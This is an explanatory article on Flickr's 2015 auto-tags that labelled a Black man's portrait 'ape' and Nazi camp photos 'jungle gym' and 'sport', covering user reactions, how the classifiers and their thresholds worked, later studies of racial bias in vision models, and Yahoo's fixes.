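# Flickr's offensive automatic photo tags of May 2015

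## What did Flickr's software do in May 2015?

Flickr is a website for storing, organising and sharing photographs. A small company called Ludicorp opened it in 2004, and Yahoo later bought the company, according to O'Reilly's *Store, Sort, and Share Your Photos*. Yahoo still owned the site in May 2015, when it held more than 11 billion photos and had 112 million registered users, according to *Flickr 4.0 update brings Uploadr tool, contextual search and more* (Burgett, 2015). That month Flickr began to display auto-tags, which are words that its image-recognition software, rather than the photographer, attaches to a photo. Most of the tags fitted the photos, but the software also tagged a portrait of a Black man "ape" and photographs of Nazi concentration camps "jungle gym" and "sport". Two weeks after the launch, these mistakes were international news.

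### What tags meant to Flickr's users

Flickr's users had always been able to type in their own tags. O'Reilly's *Sharing Photos* describes these as freeform keywords, which could be any word, number or phrase. People mostly avoid labelling their pictures, but they did a fair amount of it on Flickr. In *Why we tag*, Ames and Naaman (2007) attribute this to tags there serving a social purpose as well as a personal one. *Photo Tagging Over Time*, which followed contributors over a longer period, found that people tagged more as others paid attention to their work.

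Some members chose their tags with great care. Photo-Analogue's *Flickr's 'new' auto tags* (2015) was written by a photographer who had been on the site for eight years and had more than 2,600 photographs there. This user considered tags part of a picture's presentation, like its title and description, and used them to point viewers to what the photographer wanted them to notice. To such a user, a stray tag misfiled the picture and also interfered with its presentation.

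### The launch of 7 May

Flickr's software had been tagging photos for some time before the tags became visible. In October 2014 Rob Hess, an engineer on Flickr's computer-vision team, told The Next Web (2014) that every uploaded photo already went through image recognition to improve search, and that the software could suggest more than 1,000 tags. While the tags were still hidden, a user who had discovered them complained on Flickr's feedback forum of "inappropriate (and invisible) tags for new photos".

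The tags became visible on 7 May 2015, as part of a large redesign. Flickr was giving every user a terabyte of free storage, and people with that much space tend to upload photos without labelling them. The Next Web's *Massive Flickr overhaul coordinates new search, navigation, uploading and mobile app updates* (2015) reported that the company expected most people not to tag their photos and intended its software to do it for them. A photo of London's Tower Bridge, for example, received the tags "architecture", "outdoor", "city", "monochrome" and "skyline". The same technology ran Magic View, a new page that sorted a user's photos into more than 60 categories by what the software detected in them.

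Flickr's launch post, *It's finally easy to upload, access, organize, edit, and share any photo* (2015), promoted Magic View as "something really delightful" but did not mention that auto-tags would now appear on people's photos. Flickr announced that in a help forum thread, which Photo-Analogue quotes at length. Flickr explained there that the software would label an image "car" when it found patterns common in pictures of cars. It warned that there would be mistakes, some of them baffling ("no, your grandma doesn't look like a cat!"), and said users could delete any tag they disliked. It also asked people to post their "most hilarious (ha!) results". Whoever wrote the announcement had evidently thought about the software labelling a person as an animal, and treated it as a joke.

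Flickr also applied the auto-tags to photos that people had uploaded years before. Karen Blakeman, who runs workshops on web search, wrote a few days after the launch, in RBA's *Flickr messes up big time* (2015), that she could live with the tagging and with its being visible. Her objection was that Flickr offered no way to opt out and no tool for deleting the tags all at once. The company had left out an off switch on purpose, because Magic View and the new search depended on the tags. That explanation comes from Business Standard's *Flickr considers removing opt out option from auto-tagging after user criticism* (2015), a wire story that credits TechCrunch for its facts. (Its headline has the matter backwards: Flickr was considering whether to add an opt-out.)

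### The offensive tags

The portrait, by the photographer Corey Deshon, showed a man named William. CNNMoney reported that Flickr had tagged it "ape" and "animal", and had given the same two tags to a photo of a white woman wearing face paint. Consumerist's *Flickr Robots Auto-Tag Every Photo, Auto-Annoy Users* places the woman at a color run, an event where runners get covered in bright powder.

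Flickr created auto-tags for its search engine, so anyone who searched for "ape" would find William among the monkeys from safaris and zoos, as Gawker's *Flickr's Auto-Tagging Feature Accidentally Labeled a Black Man "Ape"* pointed out. A photographer's own tags appeared in grey boxes and the software's in white ones, but Photo-Analogue doubted that a casual visitor would know the difference. Such a visitor could easily have thought that Deshon had chosen the word "ape" to describe the man. Some people who commented under the portrait did know that the software had added the tag, and Griffin (2015), in *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes*, quotes one who called the auto-tagging "really bonkers".

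That headline, from the Independent, is in the plural, but the article describes one picture of one Black man. Other outlets also wrote of several such photos, but Deshon's portrait is the only one that Griffin, CNNMoney, Gawker or Consumerist identifies. There may well have been more among 11 billion photos. The software certainly applied the "ape" tag loosely. Blakeman found it on her photo of three hippos in Prague Zoo, along with "elephant", "tortoise", "baby", "child" and "people".

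It is a little less clear which tags Flickr gave to photographs of which concentration camps. Griffin describes a picture of a gate at Dachau tagged "jungle gym", the American term for a children's climbing frame. Burgett (2015), in *Flickr faces backlash after new system tags concentration camps ‘jungle gyms’*, reproduces a Dachau photograph by Scott Beale as one of many camp images tagged "sport" and "jungle gym". Gawker reports "sport" on photographs of both Dachau and Auschwitz. Cult of Mac's *Flickr’s lame auto-tagging feature infuriates users* printed a picture of Auschwitz with a caption saying that Flickr took it for a jungle gym, but the picture came from History.com, and the reports that link the "jungle gym" tag to a specific camp identify it as Dachau.

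Metal bars in a regular grid look something like a climbing frame, as Consumerist noted, so the tag makes some sense as a description of their shape. The software matched visual patterns and had no information about what the bars were for.

### Why these words hurt

Many of Flickr's auto-tags were wrong, but most of the errors were harmless. Tagging a Black man's portrait "ape" was not, because people have used that comparison for centuries to deny that Black people are fully human. Wulf Hund and Charles Mills trace the history in The Conversation's *Comparing black people to monkeys has a long dark simian history*. They give most weight to slavery, which treated people as property and so needed a theory that they were less than human. In 1854 the leading American text on racial difference, *Types of Mankind*, printed illustrations comparing Black people to chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans.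 Hund and Mills also show that the insult is still used, mentioning spectators who throw bananas in front of Black athletes and the ape comparisons that spread online after Barack and Michelle Obama moved into the White House. People can also make this association without open hostility. *Intersectional dehumanization in faces* cites research by Goff and colleagues showing that White Americans often associate Black people with apes, and that this affects their behavior.

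The same word on the white woman's photo was just a silly mistake. The word did very different harm in the two cases because of a history that the program had no access to.

Flickr's software tagged photos of Dachau and Auschwitz as "sport". The Nazis opened Dachau, their first concentration camp, outside Munich in March 1933, two months after Hitler came to power, according to the history site Traces of Evil. At Auschwitz they killed around 1.1 million people, according to Associated Press' *Auschwitz Museum protests death camp images on skirts, bags* (2019). Words for play are especially painful there. The Forward's *Auschwitz Museum To Visitors* reports that the museum has had to ask visitors to stop balancing on the railway tracks for photographs and to remember what happened at the site. Those visitors can at least learn why this is wrong and feel ashamed of it, but the software had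 no information about the dead when it applied the tag.

### The wider revolt

Most of the anger on Flickr's forum had nothing to do with apes or camps. The most common auto-tags were too general to be useful. One user quoted by Cult of Mac had "outdoors" on nearly every picture and "sky" on nearly half. A Flickr employee replied to such complaints that the overwhelming majority of searches included some very general term, so these tags helped people's photos get found. That is a fair answer for users who want strangers to find their photos, but it does little for those who deliberately left a word out.

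Other tags were simply wrong. Photo-Analogue describes a photo of riot police that the software tagged "flower" and "plant", although it already had the tags "Metropolitan Police", "demo" and "protest". The software evidently did not check its tags against the photographer's, which would have been an easy way to catch some of the worst cases. It tagged Blakeman's photo of a polling station "shop" and her photo of a building site "snow", perhaps because of the dust. In other photos, it tagged an airship "street sign" and a hamster "people".

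To correct the errors, users had to delete auto-tags one at a time, photo by photo, and some accounts held tens of thousands of images. Blakeman had seen reports that deleted tags sometimes came back. Flickr said that deletions would teach the software to do better, which annoyed people who paid for Pro accounts. One of them, in a comment under the Photo-Analogue post, objected to paying Flickr for the privilege of training its robots. The post also raised doubts about what the software would learn if a user deleted "outdoor" from a photo taken outdoors just because they didn't want the tag.

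Others objected to the tagging itself. The software had tagged photos that people had restricted to friends and family, and one user told Flickr, in a post that Consumerist reprinted, "You were not invited in." Flickr had a privacy setting for who could add tags to a person's photos. Blakeman had set hers to "Only you", but the software tagged her photos anyway. To avoid auto-tags altogether, users had to remove their whole account from Flickr's search, which meant strangers could no longer find them there.

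### From the forum to the news

| Date (2015) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Flickr makes auto-tags visible and opens the forum thread |
| 13 May | Business Standard puts the thread at over 1,000 replies and says Flickr is discussing an opt-out |
| 16 May | Photo-Analogue counts over 2,000 replies, the vast majority negative, and mentions photographs of Auschwitz with the tag "sport" |
| 20 May | Griffin and Burgett report the "ape" and concentration-camp tags, both quoting a statement that Flickr had given the Guardian |
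| 21 May | CNNMoney and Consumerist carry the story in the United States |

The Auschwitz error was public at least four days before newspapers reported it. On 16 May, a user ended a long complaint about "indoor" and "outdoor" by offering the error, with some bitterness, as an entry for Flickr's "most hilarious" results. Someone at the company could have read about it in time to act before the press called, but the thread had more than 2,000 replies, which may explain why nobody did.

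News coverage continued well beyond May. In June, NPR's *What Makes Algorithms Go Awry* (2015) used the story to open an interview about bias in software. By then, the summary was that Flickr had labelled "dark-skinned people" as apes, and it no longer mentioned the white woman. CNNMoney's *Flickr labeled photos with racist and offensive tags* (2015) returned to the episode on 17 December and said that Flickr had fixed the problems.

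### Thomas Hawk's defence

The photographer Thomas Hawk, one of Flickr's heaviest users with over 100,000 pictures on the site, defended the company in the week of the news reports. In *More Thoughts on Flickr 4.0*, he argued that image recognition always produces false positives, meaning tags that don't fit the photo. He said the press had made a scandal of a few of them because scandal brings clicks, and most readers go by the headline. He wrote that the people at Flickr were not racist and that their software would improve as users reported its errors. He also said that some regulars on the forum opposed every change Flickr made.

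The arithmetic supports his point about false positives, since even one bad tag per million photos would have left Flickr with 11,000. He also has a point about headlines. By his account, CNN's headline called the auto-tags "racist and offensive", while the article said that the software did not seem to take skin colour into account. But a Flickr user had written about the Auschwitz tag days earlier, so the press did not invent the grievance. And because errors were certain, there was reason to think beforehand about which ones would be intolerable, and about whether to put the software's guesses on billions of existing photos without asking anybody.

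Hawk partly agreed with the critics on that last point. On launch day he had noted that private photos never appear in other people's searches, which addresses the fear of exposure but not the complaint about trespassing. Two weeks later he wanted Flickr to add an opt-out, though he guessed that 99.9% of users would leave auto-tagging on. He labelled his own photos by hand before uploading them, and after looking at Magic View once, he did not expect to use it again.

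## How could the software produce these tags, and was it racial bias?

Hawk was right that a program tagging billions of photos will get some of them wrong. Flickr's engineers had written enough about their program to show how it could tag a portrait "ape". Yahoo never published figures showing whether it did this more often to Black people than to white people. The best evidence on that question comes from tests of other systems.

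### From photo to tag

Until 2014, Flickr's search relied on the camera's data and any title, description and tags the owner had typed. In a post that year, Flickr's engineers wrote that the site had never been able to "see" the photograph itself. Yahoo, Flickr's owner, had bought two image-recognition companies in 2013. In August it acquired IQ Engines, whose software identified objects, scenes, landmarks and people, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo acquires IQ Engines to shut it down* (2013). In October it bought LookFlow and brought over its five engineers, according to CIO. The IQ Engines code became the core of the tagging system. Flickr's team first ran it over 10 billion stored photos, going back to 2004, and then on new uploads, according to The Next Platform's *The Yahoo Behind Fresh Deep Learning Approaches at Flickr*.

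The clearest description of the recognition step is in an October 2014 post by Flickr's engineers about PARK or BIRD, a toy website they had built in response to a webcomic. The site told users whether a photo was taken in a US national park and whether it showed a bird. It determined the location from the photo's GPS data alone and, according to The Next Web's *National park or bird?* (2014), used Flickr's own tagging software to detect birds.

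That software worked in two stages. The first was a deep convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through a stack of layers, each computing its numbers from the output of the layer below. After training on millions of images, the lowest layer might respond to short lines, corners and small arcs, the next to circles and other basic shapes, higher layers to eyes and beaks, and still higher ones to heads and wings. The network then output a short list of numbers that summarised the picture. In the second stage, more than 1,000 classifiers each used that list to give a yes or no for one tag.

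This design allowed Flickr's software to tag a photo "ape" even when it had also tagged it "people" with high confidence. A program limited to one label per photo would have had to choose between them. Blakeman's photo of three hippos, described on RBA, got the tags "people" and "ape" but not "hippo". The software had little more than 1,000 tags, so it may not have had a hippo classifier, though this is a guess.

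Flickr could easily have added a rule that withheld "ape" whenever "people" scored high. The rule would have withheld a correct tag from some photos of zoo visitors with chimpanzees, and it would have worked only when the "people" classifier was correct. The engineers do not mention such a rule in their post.

The classifiers made separate decisions, but they all used the same list of numbers, so their errors were not independent. If the network produces similar numbers for a portrait and for photos of apes, the "ape" and "animal" classifiers are both likely to apply their tags. William's portrait received both tags, so the two wrong tags probably came from one mistake.

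The network also took in only the image, so a title or tag reading "Dachau" did not make "jungle gym" less likely. Magic View similarly sorted people's photos only by the auto-tags, not by the tags they had typed themselves.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Each yes or no is based on a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the tag appears. *Tag Prediction at Flickr* (Boakye, Farfade and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of how Yahoo handled this. It first appeared in December 2016, 19 months after the incident, and covers 4,562 tags, while the 2014 post gives the number as "more than 1000". The paper may well describe a later system than the one that tagged William's portrait.

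The system in the paper turns a classifier's raw score into a probability with this formula, called a sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s − b))

Here s is the raw score for a tag on a given photo, p is the estimated probability that the tag fits, and b is a number that the engineers set separately for each tag. They call b a "bias term", which has nothing to do with prejudice. With a raw score of 2, p is 0.88 if b is 0, but only 0.5 if b is −2. Lowering b for a tag reduces p on every photo, so the classifier is less likely to apply that tag.

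This is meant to calibrate the scores, so that 0.8 for "cat" means the same as 0.8 for "flower". Ideally the engineers would have computed b from the training data, but their labels came from Flickr's users, who leave most things untagged. On average, each photo had about 1.07 of the relevant tags. A photo without the tag "dog" may still have a dog in it, so the engineers couldn't tell from the tags how common dogs were.

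They set b by hand instead. They ran the classifiers on 100,000 random photos, looked at the ones that scored about 0.9 for a tag, and adjusted b until nine out of ten were right. They described this as "cumbersome and error-prone" but thought it was still necessary.

Even if Flickr had done the same thing in 2015, the check could easily have missed the problem. A classifier passes if it is right on an average of nine photos out of ten, whether the tenth shows a hippo, a statue or a Black man. Rare mistakes are also unlikely to turn up in the sample. An error that affects one photo in a million has about a one in ten chance of appearing among 100,000 random photos.

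How high the threshold should be depends on what the mistakes cost. The following is an illustration, and there is no sign that Flickr used such a rule. Let F be the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a missing tag. If a tag has probability p of being right, showing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × M. Showing the tag is the cheaper choice when

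p > F / (F + M)

If a wrong "beach" tag is nine times as bad as a missing one, the threshold is 0.9. If calling a person an "ape" is 999 times as bad as leaving the word off a picture of a gorilla, the threshold rises to 0.999. A single threshold for all tags cannot suit both words. Boakye and colleagues recognised that a wrong tag could be much worse than a missing one, and gave "old" and "fat" as examples.

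A stricter threshold helps only if scores that high are reliable. To be 95% sure that an "ape" tag scored at 0.999 is wrong no more than once in a thousand times, someone would have to check about 3,000 such photos and find no errors. The harm from a false positive also depends on who is in the picture. An "ape" tag on three hippos is funny, but the classifier could not distinguish that mistake from the one on William's photo, so the threshold would have to be set for the more harmful mistake.

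The archive was also large, at 12 billion photos according to The Next Platform. Each photo went through more than 1,000 classifiers, for a total of over 12 trillion yes-or-no decisions. If the mistakes Hawk considered inevitable occurred once per million photos, there would be 12,000 of them, or less than one per billion decisions. Even that low error rate could hurt thousands of people, and it would matter a great deal whether the errors were spread evenly.

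### Did race play a part?

Flickr had also tagged a white woman "ape" and "animal", and CNNMoney concluded that the algorithm "does not appear to be taking a person's skin color into consideration". This is probably right in the narrow sense that nobody gave the software information about people's race. The engineers' description doesn't suggest that they did, and Flickr said that its staff did not tag photos. But the network worked from pixels, which in a portrait include skin colour, so it could treat groups differently without anyone having told it to.

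Two photos are not enough to show whether the software mislabelled Black people more often than white people. Suppose that Flickr held 20 million portraits of each group, and that the software tagged 200 of the Black people and 20 of the white people "ape". That would be a severe racial disparity, but a reporter could still find one example of each. They could also find one of each if the error rates were equal, or if the rate were higher for white people.

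The woman's photo is a particularly poor test of skin colour, because she had paint on her face. William's portrait is also limited as evidence for the other side, because it proves that the software could make this mistake about a Black man but doesn't show how often it did.

Yahoo could have checked for racial bias by finding every photo auto-tagged "ape", picking out the ones that showed people, and comparing them with a random sample of portraits. It does not appear to have published the results of any such comparison, or an explanation of what caused the tags. The statement that Griffin quotes acknowledges "inaccurate auto-tags" and promises a fix, but does not explain what had gone wrong. The 2016 paper does not discuss the incident.

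The remaining explanations are guesses. The most familiar is that the training photos included too few Black people, so the network learned a poor boundary between dark-skinned faces and other dark subjects. Another is that some users had typed the insult as a tag and the software learned it from them, which could have happened if the 2015 classifiers, like the later ones, learned from users' tags. The "ape" classifier may also have been too loose, as the hippos suggest, and made the same error about everyone. All three explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true. None is established, because the engineers wrote in their 2014 post only that they trained the network on "millions of images", without specifying which ones.

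### Tests that measured error rates

In 2021, OpenAI ran the kind of test that Flickr's case lacked, on its own model CLIP. CLIP learned from images paired with text and can sort photos into any categories a user types in. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had it classify 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. It could choose from 14 ordinary labels, one for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders, as well as four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, had reported this test's results by race a few months earlier.

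| Group, as FairFace labels it | Given a non-human label | Given a crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP put white faces in the non-human categories fairly often, but it put Black faces there 2.6 times as often. One mislabelled face from each group would not have revealed this difference, so such examples can't establish CNNMoney's claim that skin colour made no difference to Flickr's tags. CLIP gave crime labels to white faces more often than to Black ones, so the group a model mislabels more often can depend on the type of label.

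This is some reason to suspect that Flickr's error rates were uneven too, but CLIP is a different model and the test was artificial. CLIP had to assign one of 21 labels to every face, whereas Flickr's classifiers could all have returned "no". The results also depended heavily on which labels were available. Children and teenagers were mislabeled especially often, but when the researchers added the label "child", the share of 10-to-19-year-olds given a non-human or crime-related label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%.

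More recent studies disagree about how common the non-human errors are. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of CLIP and a newer model, BLIP-2, on videos of more than 5,500 people from seven countries. It used 1,000 standard object categories plus "people" and "face", and counted 18 kinds of primate, "pig" and "cockroach" as harmful. On average, the models produced harmful results for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. BLIP-2's rates were lower, at 44.5% and 6.7%, but the gap between them was wider in relative terms. Face masks cut the rate sharply, which suggests that the models were responding to features such as the mouth and nose and not just to skin tone.

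Those percentages are high partly because of how the study counted. It called a result harmful if most of a model's five best guesses were on the list, so a model that ranked "people" first and "face" second would still fail if its next three guesses were kinds of monkey. That is a good reason to distrust 72.9% as an estimate of how often a working photo site would give someone an insulting tag. It does not explain the gap, because the same rule applied to everybody.

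Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, got a very different result when they tested 14 openly available CLIP-type models on studio portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt. The possible labels were OpenAI's seven offensive ones plus "human being". Scores for the non-human labels were close to zero for every group. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it conflicts with the paper's own figures.) The offensive labels that did appear were about crime. One large model labelled 12% of Black men "criminal" when trained on 400 million images, and 77% when trained on 2 billion. For white men the share rose from 8% to 61%. In the smaller models, more data generally had the opposite effect.

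The two studies from 2024 used different photos, labels and scoring rules, so they can both be right about what they measured. Birhane and colleagues warn that changing the labels or the wording around them could easily reverse their results. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews the research on CLIP and also notes how much results depend on such choices. It reports near-universal agreement that CLIP learned its biases from stereotypes in its web training data. This gives the guesses about Flickr's training data some support by analogy.

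Some models pass this kind of test. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a 0.0% rate of non-human labels for every gender, skin tone and age group it tested. The model attached crime-related labels in two cases, both with bars in the background that looked like prison bars. Flickr's software had made the reverse mistake when it identified a gate at Dachau as a climbing frame. A rate that rounds to 0.0% does not rule out one-in-a-million errors, which matter in an archive the size of Flickr's.

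The association between Black people and primates was still present in new models as of October 2026. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, tested SteerViT, a model that highlights whatever part of an image a typed phrase refers to. They showed it grids of four computer-generated people who differed only in race. When they typed "the monkey", the model highlighted the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often than when they typed "the dog". SteerViT always highlights something, even when, as here, nothing in the image matches the phrase.

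The effect was much less certain on photographs of real people. The gap between primate words and "the dog" was 3.3 points, and the margin of error included zero once the researchers allowed for their choice of prompts. The gap also varied among the model's seven versions, one of which had a 9-point gap in the opposite direction. Among four other models tested on the generated faces, CLIPSeg and Grounding-DINO had gaps of about 2 points, which could be chance. SAM 3 had a gap of about 5 points, and Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered that there was no monkey. After the researchers retrained part of SteerViT to refuse some requests and to spread its attention evenly when nothing in the image justified singling anyone out, the 12.8-point gap on the generated faces fell to zero.

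## What did Yahoo say and change?

Months before the auto-tags became visible, Flickr received a complaint about an offensive one, and its staff responded by deleting words from the tag vocabulary.

### The complaint of December 2014

By 19 December 2014, a parent had written to Flickr's feedback forum about a studio photo of their 10-year-old daughter in a child's dress. The parent had uploaded it as a test, with no title, description or tags, and it got more than ten views within ten minutes. The parent worked out from the viewing statistics Flickr gives paying members that the site was attaching hidden tags to the picture.

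Flickr's staff called this an "important issue". They replied that auto-tags like "bikini" and "swimsuit" were not appropriate "until we can handle cases like this better", and that they had removed them. They also agreed that members should have more control over auto-tags and promised it "soon".

Flickr's staff used label removal, which means they deleted a word from the tag vocabulary and left the recognition model unchanged. With "bikini" removed, the software could no longer apply that tag to a child's portrait, but it also couldn't apply it to a photo of someone wearing a bikini. The removal didn't fix whatever had misled the classifier, and the staff evidently regarded it as a stopgap.

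So Flickr knew before the launch that its software could attach a harmful word to a picture of a person, and it could quickly block any particular word. It had little more than 1,000 tags at the time, so someone could have checked the rest in an afternoon for words that would be intolerable on the wrong photo. Either nobody did this, or whoever did it left "ape" in the vocabulary.

### The statement of May 2015

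In May 2015, Flickr told the press that it was aware of "issues with inaccurate auto-tags" and was working on a fix. The rest of its statement closely matched its launch announcement of 7 May, which Photo-Analogue had already quoted. In that announcement, Flickr said it was "very proud" of its technology and "the first to admit there will be mistakes". For the press, Flickr changed "we will constantly be working to improve the experience" to "we are constantly working" but kept "there will be mistakes" in the future tense.

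In the announcement, that sentence introduced a joke about somebody's grandmother and a cat. Two weeks later it was the reply to complaints about tags on photos of a Black man and Auschwitz, and it mentioned neither. The word "inaccurate" doesn't describe what was wrong with the tag on William's portrait, though it is fair for a polling station tagged "shop".

The statement contains no apology, and CNNMoney, Burgett, Consumerist and Cult of Mac do not report one. Flickr may have apologised to the photographer privately, or somewhere in the thousands of replies on its help forum. It did apologise publicly that month because many members could not upload photos on the weekend after the launch. Hawk quotes the community manager, Matthew Almon Roth, apologising "for the inconvenience this has caused many of you".

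### What happened to the offensive tags

Burgett reported on 20 May that the word "ape" seemed to have disappeared from Flickr's tag vocabulary. Cult of Mac found it gone from both William's portrait and the photo of the white woman, but "animal" was still on the portrait. On 21 May CNNMoney wrote that Flickr had corrected both mistakes. Flickr may have removed "animal" by then, or the reporter may have checked only for "ape".

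Burgett was right to write "seemingly", because a visitor to a photo's page cannot tell whether the owner deleted a missing tag, staff deleted it from that photo, or Flickr dropped the word everywhere. Checking photos of real gorillas would have helped, since they would also have lost the tag if Flickr had dropped the word. Label removal is still the most likely explanation, because Flickr had done it before and acted very quickly this time. A retrained model would probably also have stopped tagging the portrait "animal", because both tags probably came from the same mistake.

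Reports conflict on whether the offensive tags still appeared on photos of concentration camps. Burgett wrote on 20 May that "sport" was gone from those photos, but CNNMoney wrote the next day that the errors remained. Both could be right, since "jungle gym" may have remained and Burgett mentions only "sport". They may also have looked at different photos.

Removing the "jungle gym" label would have worked well, since few people would miss it, but removing "sport" would have been a poor fix because people upload many photos of sport. Flickr could instead have withheld both tags wherever the owner had typed "Dachau" or "Auschwitz", but no outlet reports that it did. CNNMoney returned to the story in December 2015 and wrote that Flickr had "since fixed the issues", without explaining how.

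### The opt-out, the hidden tags and the delete button

Users mostly wanted a way to turn auto-tagging off. Business Standard reported that Flickr was discussing an opt-out, but Tech Monitor reported that Flickr was building one. Both cite TechCrunch, so they are not independent evidence.

By 16 May, a request titled "Auto-tagging needs opt-out" ranked 13th on Flickr's feedback forum. By 26 August, it had risen to 7th and had 57 comments, but Flickr still marked it "Gathering feedback", eight months after staff had promised more control "soon". The launch did let members delete individual auto-tags, which they could not do while the tags were invisible.

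Flickr later added a setting that only hid the tags. RBA's *Flickr no longer allows easy deletion of automatic tags* explains that the option, under Privacy and Permissions, took auto-tags off the page but left them in Flickr's search. PicBackMan's *How to hide tags added by Flickr?*, an undated guide from a photo-backup company, also directs users to the Privacy and Permissions page. If the software had tagged a portrait "ape", the owner could hide the word from visitors, but a search for apes would still bring up the portrait. The parent had complained in 2014 about hidden tags that strangers could search.

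In the same RBA post, Karen Blakeman reports that Flickr had withdrawn the delete button, a small cross that appeared when a user hovered over an auto-tag. Users then had to type in a tag identical to the unwanted one and delete their own copy, which also removed Flickr's. In an update at the top of the post, she says that Flickr had restored the button. She gives no reason for either change.

The post is undated, but on Blakeman's blog it falls between a post about a photo dated 11 March 2016 and RBA's *SmugMug buys Flickr*, from about April 2018. Flickr therefore withdrew the button in those two years, probably in 2016, since Blakeman wrote that auto-tagging had been going on for "a couple of years". Flickr had probably restored it by the time of the sale, when she described deleting odd tags from new uploads as "not too onerous". The hiding setting already existed when Flickr withdrew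 the button, but its introduction can't be dated more closely.

### Did deletions teach the software anything?

Flickr told users that its software would learn from every wrong tag they deleted. This is plausible for some tags but doubtful for others, because a deletion shows only that the owner did not want the tag.

Blakeman's photo from March 2016, for example, showed a piece of star anise, and the software's tags for it included "landscape", "tree", "forest", "pattern" and "minimalism". She planned to delete the tags that would not help people searching. She kept "minimalism" because she liked it, although she thought it described the spice poorly. A program that treated her choices as corrections would have counted "minimalism" as a correct tag.

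Suppose, as an invented example, that the software tags 1,000 photos "outdoor" and is right about 950 of them. The owners delete the tag from 30 of the 50 wrongly tagged photos. They also delete it from 95 of the correctly tagged photos because they find the word useless. Of these 125 deletions, 76% would train the classifier to treat an outdoor photo as an indoor one. This problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because there are more correct tags for people to dislike.

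Deletions of "ape" should be a clearer sign of error, since few people would remove the tag from a photo of a gorilla. But the tag was rare, so the system would have had few deletions to learn from, and each would have happened only after someone found the word on a picture of a person.

It is also unclear whether Flickr ever used the deletions. According to Burgett, its spokesperson said the algorithms would learn as users added and deleted tags. The 2016 paper by Boakye and colleagues, most of whom worked at Yahoo, supports the claim about added tags, because they trained their models on the titles, tags and descriptions that users had typed. They do not mention deleted auto-tags. Flickr may have used them in some other system, but there is no published evidence that it did.

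In May 2015, RBA passed on reports that deleted tags sometimes came back. A post by Flickr's engineers about the database behind Magic View suggests a possible cause. The database held two sets of values for each photo, one that Flickr updated continuously and one from occasional bulk runs over the whole archive. The continuously updated value normally took priority, but after a bulk run it could be the older of the two, so the engineers sometimes had to "repair" the record. If a repair replaced a user's deletion with the software's latest output, the tag would reappear. This is a guess, because the engineers do not discuss deletions. If it is correct, the software had assigned the same tag to the photo again, so it had not learned from the deletion.

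### Removing a word or retraining the model

Once Flickr removes "ape" from its tag vocabulary, the software cannot call anybody an ape, however badly the classifier performs. Removing a label is also quick and doesn't require anyone to understand what caused the error. Google used the same method for its own racist label a few weeks later.

Removing a word from the automatic tags also removes correct tags. Photos of orangutans lose the tag "ape", and people who search for apes find only the photos that photographers labelled themselves. This is a small loss for "ape", but it would be larger for more common words. It would be very large for "animal", the other tag on William's portrait, because Flickr has many photos of pets and wildlife.

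Removal also works on only one word at a time. All the classifiers use the same numbers, so those for "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "baboon" may make the same mistake as the one for "ape". Someone has to think of each word in advance or wait for the next complaint.

Retraining is meant to correct the mistake itself. The engineers would collect more portraits of the people the software mislabels, mark them as people, and train the network until it separates them from apes. If this succeeds, it improves every related tag, and the software can still tag orangutans. But it might only make the error rarer, and it can introduce new errors. Flickr would have needed to test the retrained network on a very large number of faces before letting it use the "ape" tag again.

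After retraining, Flickr would also have had to replace the old tags across its archive. Flickr's engineers described how long part of that job took for 12 billion photos and videos:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Bulk load | about 7 hours |
| Bulk load with repair of older records | about 14 hours |
| Through the system that handled new uploads | 28 days (estimate) |

The system for new uploads read each record, changed it and wrote it back before moving on. It would have taken 28 days to process the whole archive, at about 5,000 photos a second. The bulk load handled nearly 500,000 a second because it only wrote, putting its results in separate columns so that it would not overwrite newer data.

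These times cover loading finished tags and building the indexes, but not training a network or running it on 12 billion photos. The post gives no figures for either of those steps. Once the new tags existed, though, updating the archive was not a major obstacle. The engineers wrote that they reloaded the archive every time they improved their algorithms, so Flickr had a routine for delivering a better model. Whether any of those improvements dealt with the confusion between people and apes is unknown.

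Flickr could have combined the two methods by removing "ape" on the first day, retraining the model over the following months, and restoring the word after testing. It could also have had people review tags. Cult of Mac asked why nobody had checked them before they went live. Checking every tag was impossible, but checking only the photos tagged "ape" may have been feasible. If the software had given that tag to one photo in 100,000, there would have been 120,000 to check in an archive of 12 billion. At five seconds each, one person could have checked them in about four working weeks. New uploads would also have needed checking, but there would have been far fewer of them.

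### "Sensitive" tags in the 2016 paper

By December 2016, Yahoo's researchers had at least a written policy for words like these. Boakye and colleagues reviewed by hand the 10,000 tags that the most Flickr users had typed. They dropped numbers, place names and non-English words. They also dropped "sensitive" tags such as "old" and "fat", because a false positive could do harm. That left 4,562 tags.

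They also wanted to be able to turn off a single classifier, and so remove its label, if it produced "unacceptable edge-cases". They gave this as one reason for calibrating the scores. The paper does not mention William's portrait, but someone at Yahoo very likely had it in mind.

Surprisingly, the list of tags in the paper's appendix includes "ape", "baboon", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "gorilla". It also includes "bikini", which Flickr's staff had removed in 2014, and "fat", which the paper's own text gives as an example of an excluded tag. Other tags on the list are "elderly", "bald", "drunk" and "beggar", which would be cruel on some portraits.

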